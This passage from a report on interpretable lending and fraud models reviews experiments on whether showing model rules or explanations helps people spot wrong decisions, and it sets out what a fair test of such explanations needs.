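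When people saw the figures, they tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no difference to their preference. The number matters because the 53% has a standard error of almost 7 points, while the 52% has one of less than 2. A loan officer may likewise trust a line with a 60% default rate based on 10 borrowers more than one with a 55% rate based on 2,000. Printing a range for each risk, as Bayesian rule lists do, might help because readers wouldn't have to work out the uncertainty from the number of people.

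### Rules that contradict what people know

Readers can reject a short, clear rule because it contradicts what they know. Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules in which each input's effect was in the direction they expected. In some of the short churn rules that RIPPER learned, described in the marketing section, an input's effect was the opposite of what managers expected.

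The loan model that Lumadjeng and colleagues showed to their respondents has such a fault. Its directional rule lists "income is high" as a sign of default, and its scorecard adds a point for it. The formula may be correct, since the effect of income depends on the other inputs, and people with higher incomes may take out larger loans. But a loan officer will probably think the rule is wrong. Income has only about a ninth of the weight of interest received in the pruned formula, so the lender could probably drop it without changing the predictions much. The lender could also retrain the model with a monotonic constraint on income.

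The account-fraud model has a more serious fault. The pruned formula gives the customer's sex about a fiftieth of the weight of the number of accounts that share an internet address. Rounding would have given sex no points on the scorecard, but Lumadjeng and colleagues give every remaining input at least one point to keep it visible. A customer who meets both sharing conditions has 7 points, and the scorecard flags anyone with 8. If that customer's purchase was large, their sex alone decides whether the scorecard flags them. The tally requires all four conditions, so it can flag customers of only one sex.

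## Do visible rules help people catch wrong decisions?

Anyone who reads the whole account-fraud scorecard can see that it gives a point for the customer's sex. Refused applicants and loan officers have a harder task, because they see one decision at a time and have to judge whether it is wrong. People can understand a rule, and even like it, without getting better at spotting wrong decisions.

### The UK regulator's experiment

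The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the UK, tested whether visible rules help people catch wrong decisions in an experiment with 8,860 UK adults recruited online (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). The experiment used a small decision tree, trained on the FCA's credit records to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment in the next 12 months.

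Each participant imagined being five credit card applicants in turn. They read the applicant's profile, the lender's decision and an explanation of it. They could then accept the decision, challenge it or say that they didn't know, and they earned money for correct answers. The researchers told them to treat the profile as true and warned them that the algorithm could make errors. Three of the five decisions were wrong:

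| Decision | The applicant | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | No debt collections, £40,000 income | Right |
| Refused | Four debt collections, 96% of card limit used, £21,117 income | Right |
| Refused | Same as the first applicant, but the lender's record shows a debt collection | Wrong: false record |
| Refused | One debt collection, 11% of card limit used, £180,000 income | Wrong: relies on one input |
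| Refused | One late payment, 80% of card limit used, £280,000 income | Wrong: ignores income |

The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data list gave all six facts the lender held, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. It included a note that the algorithm didn't always use every fact.
- The input explanation gave only the facts that the tree had used for this applicant, how important each one was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
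- The combined explanation added the sources and averages to the input explanation.
- The rule explanation added the tree's exact rule to the combined explanation.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces these messages. The rule for the applicant earning £180,000 rejected anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the last 24 months, which means one or more. The rule for the applicant earning £280,000 had four conditions, none of them about income.

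| Correct judgements | Data list | Inputs | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Right refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| False record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Relies on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignores income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

People who saw the rule did 7 points worse overall than people who saw the data list. They did 18 points worse when the tree relied on one input and 20 points worse when it ignored income.

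These two groups differed in more than the rule. The data list put the £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166, which made the refusal look odd. The other three explanations left income out because the tree hadn't used it, although everyone could still find it in the profile. The last two columns differ only in the rule, so they give the fair comparison. Adding the rule lowered correct judgements by about 4 points overall. The drop was 2 points for the false record, 12 for the reliance on one input and 5 for the ignored income, and there was no change for the right decisions. With about 2,200 people in each group, a gap of 12 points is far too large to be chance.

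### Confidence and reasons

The group with the rule judged fewer decisions correctly than the group with the data list, but more of its members said they had enough information (78% versus 62%). More of them also felt confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision (76% versus 72%). That share was highest, at 78%, in the group with the input explanation, which also judged fewer decisions correctly than the group with the data list. A lender that only asked customers what they thought of the explanations would therefore choose one of the less effective ones.

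The rule also seems to have misled people about how the lender works. All the messages explained that the algorithm only helps staff find risky applications, but when asked, 34% of people shown the rule chose the correct description, compared with 46% of people shown the data list. One possible reason is that the rule ended with "Reject the application", which sounds like an automatic decision.

Participants who challenged a decision also had to choose a reason from a list. This matters because the lender promised to reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. Combining the two results gives the share of people who challenged the decision and chose the right reason. For the false record, this was about 63% with the data list and 73% to 75% with the other three explanations. For the ignored income, it was about 31% with the data list and 14% to 16% with the others.

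Naming the inputs that counted, much as a US refusal letter does, helped people correct a false record but made them worse at noticing that the lender should have considered something else. Showing the exact rule had no further effect in either case. When the problem was the tree's reliance on one input, few people in any group chose the right reason, but the FCA notes that most picked the similar one about ignored information.

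### Why a visible rule might hide a mistake

Belton and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that an error is easier to spot among fewer facts. For the false record, the data list had six lines, while the input explanation had one, the debt collection that never happened. If this is right, the input explanation's advantage would shrink or reverse for a model that uses many inputs.

Their other explanation is that seeing how the algorithm works leads people to check whether it followed its logic instead of asking whether the logic is sound. Among the 100 invented borrowers, the lender refuses 30 under the rule "refuse if the borrower missed a payment", and 10 of them would have repaid. All 30 can confirm from their records that the lender applied the rule correctly, but this doesn't help the 10 see that the rule is wrong about them.

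The experiment wasn't designed to test either explanation. A third possibility is that people found the rule persuasive. Many would agree that a recent debt collection is a good reason to refuse a credit card, and the rule shows them that reason.

This possibility matters because the applicants were invented and never repaid or missed a payment, so the researchers had to decide which refusals were wrong. They called a decision wrong if it conflicted with their own predictions of missed payments, and they built the three wrong refusals to match known types of model error. Of these errors, participants could check only the false record against the profile. Someone who accepted the refusal of the applicant earning £180,000 may have judged reasonably, since that applicant had an unpaid debt. The largest effects in the experiment therefore come from the cases where the right answer is most open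 to dispute.

The setting also differed from a real refusal. Real applicants have more to lose and know more about their own finances than a six-line profile contains. They usually aren't warned that the algorithm makes errors, and probably far fewer than three in four real refusals are wrong. Belton and colleagues say that their simplified algorithm may not reflect how lenders make decisions, and that the results may be specific to their design.

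### Flats with too many bathrooms

Belton and colleagues compare their results with four earlier experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In those experiments, 3,800 people in the US estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, and both versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the flats.

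Most of the flats were ordinary, but one had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants with a model overestimated this flat's price compared with those without one. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than those who couldn't. The second experiment used prices scaled down to typical US levels and found the same result.

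People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output, so that model was easier to simulate, in Lipton's sense. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, even though copying them would have worked better than adjusting them. People did worst on those flats with the visible eight-input model.

Two further experiments suggest why people with visible weights did worse on the unusual flat. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, half of the participants saw a warning next to flats with unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with visible weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues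 conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the flat itself.

Both remedies would suit a lender. Loan officers could record their own view before seeing the model's, and software could flag applications that differ from most past ones. Officers could also keep the model's rules hidden until they want to see them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

These experiments are consistent with the claim that readable models make faults easier to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the fault by reading the weights, and designed the three-bathroom flat to exploit it. An analyst who studies a model for an afternoon can find faults the same way, but someone pricing one flat after another may not. The participants were lay people using a linear model, so people using a rule list might behave differently.

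### Loan advice with four kinds of explanation

Visible rules might work better for people who enjoy thinking hard. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested this with 288 people, who each decided on eight loan applications after eight practice ones. A random forest that was right about 83% of test cases gave advice. One group saw no advice and one saw the advice without an explanation. The other four groups saw the advice with one of these:

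- three similar past applications
- SHAP values
- an anchor rule for the forest's decision
- three counterfactual versions of the application

None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly at the preset threshold of 0.01, though counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015). A follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals helped mainly when the advice was wrong. People rated them harder to understand than SHAP values. With 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

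The researchers used six questions to measure "need for cognition", a person's enjoyment of mental effort, and split participants into a high and a low group. Among people who saw explanations, the two groups were about equally accurate and found the task equally hard. Both ranked the facts about the applicant as the most important information and the explanation second.

Participants were bad at rejecting wrong advice. The forest was wrong about three of the eight loans, and people overruled it in only 15% to 28% of those cases. They also overruled correct advice, in up to 56% of cases when the forest's reported confidence was low. Averaged over the eight loans, people who saw the advice were right about 52% of the time, but they would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had always followed it.

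The study's design partly explains this. The screen showed that the forest was 83% accurate, but the researchers chose loans on which it was right only five times out of eight, so people who trusted the stated figure were behaving sensibly. The anchor was also a rule produced to explain the black-box forest's prediction after it was made, so the result doesn't apply to a rule list that makes the decision itself.

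### Fraud analysts and real payments

Professionals might do better than lay people because they know which facts matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review card payments for an online shop. The shop's random forest scores each payment, and the analysts decide on those with inconclusive scores. The researchers picked past payments with known outcomes, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the forest's score, and finally both with one of three kinds of explanation. One kind came from TreeInterpreter, which, like SHAP, divides a tree model's prediction among its inputs.

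| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

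The score made the analysts about 25% faster but reduced their accuracy to barely better than chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest this may be because the analysts review only payments close to the forest's cut-off, where the score is least certain. A loan officer who reviews borderline applications is in the same position.

The analysts were less accurate when they saw the score with the data than when they saw the data alone. This drop had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only at the researchers' 10% threshold. Explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the extra speed.

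### The same analysts with money as the measure

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and payments they hadn't seen before, under conditions closer to their real work. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate among those the analysts review. The analysts could also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their job. Each condition had 500 payments.

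The fraud rate alone can change which method looks best. Suppose the analysts in the earlier experiment had caught the same share of frauds and refused the same share of honest payments, but only 15% of payments were fraudulent. Their accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations, so the data alone would no longer have come first. Approving every payment would have been more accurate than any of these, at 85%.

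Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions:

loss = [Σ over blocked honest payments (β + δλ)v + Σ over approved frauds αv] / Σ over all honest payments (1 + λ)v.

Here v is the value of the payment, and λ is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of v. β is the chance that a blocked customer gives up on this purchase, δ is the chance that the shop loses their future spending, and α is the cost of an approved fraud per dollar.

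As an invented example, let β = 0.5, δ = 0.1, λ = 2 and α = 2, and suppose the honest payments total $1,000. Two analysts who each make one mistake are equally accurate, but one who blocks an honest $50 payment costs the shop $35 of a possible $3,000, or 1.2%, while one who approves a $500 fraud costs it $1,000, or 33%.

The study also had two control conditions, in which the analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations. If these help as much as real ones, the benefit comes from having something extra on the screen rather than from its content.

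Under these conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter helped the analysts. This study reflects daily work better than the earlier experiment because it uses the real fraud rate and the costs that matter to the shop, but it still relies on the same few people at one company. All the explanations described a random forest, so the result applies to post-hoc explanations, not to readable models.

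### What a fair test needs

The five studies differ in whom they tested and what they compared:

| Study | People | A group without the model? | A group with its answer but no explanation? | Problem cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belton and colleagues | 8,860 lay people | No | No | 3 wrong decisions out of 5 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 lay people | In two of four experiments | Yes | 2 unusual flats out of 12 or 8 |
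| Cau and Spano | 288 lay people | Yes | Yes | 3 wrong predictions out of 8 |
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Yes | Yes | 50% of payments fraudulent |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same analysts | Yes | Yes | 15% of payments fraudulent |

A test of explanations needs a group that sees the model's answer without one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the answer or the explanation made the difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study of five anaesthetists because no group had the model alone. The doctors predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than on their own, but the model's answer might have been enough. Belton and colleagues left out a no-explanation group because they thought that judging a decision without any information about it would reveal little. Their experiment can therefore rank the four explanations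 but can't show whether any is better than none. A group without the model is also useful because it shows whether people do better alone, as the fraud analysts may have done.

A study of whether visible rules help people catch wrong decisions must include some wrong decisions, and the researchers must know which ones they are. In lending this is difficult, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One option is to use loans that the lender granted but a new model would have refused, since their outcomes are known. But these borrowers all passed the old model, so they may be safer than the applicants it turned away.

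A study also needs more reviews when wrong decisions are rare. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 71% to 59%, the rule's effect on the reliance error, takes about 240 judgements of wrong decisions in each group. If one refusal in ten is wrong, each group has to review about 2,400 refusals. One loan officer reviewing 40 a day would need 60 working days to do this for one group, and more in practice because one person's judgements resemble each other. Researchers can save time by including more wrong decisions than usual, but people who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers then need to reweight the results to the real error rate, and they should count how often people challenge right decisions as well as wrong ones.

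Experiments should measure the quality of people's decisions, in money if possible, and the time they take. Trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes. In the FCA's experiment, people felt more confident with the explanations that made them less accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues also warn against testing whether people can predict the model's output, because this skill did not predict how well explanations helped people with a real task. In the flat experiments, too, the people who were best at predicting the model's output were no better at pricing flats.

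The participants should be the people who will use the explanation, and they should work with real data. Refusal letters go to applicants, so a large sample of lay people is reasonable, although people whom a lender has refused would be better. For a screen in a bank's back office, the participants should be loan officers, and for a marketing model, they should be the managers who plan campaigns. Three professionals are too few to separate the effect of an explanation from one person's habits, so a lender would need to recruit more staff or work with other lenders.

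A lender choosing between a readable model and a black box also has to test how well staff catch each model's own mistakes. On the HELOC data, the single rule was wrong about 29.3% of borrowers and the neural network about 25.2%. If staff corrected a third of the rule's mistakes but only a fifth of the network's, and left all the right decisions alone, the rule with staff would be wrong about 19.5% of borrowers and the network with staff about 20.2%. If staff corrected a fifth of each model's mistakes, the network's error rate would be more than 3 points lower than the rule's. None of the five studies compared a rule list with an explained black box in this way.
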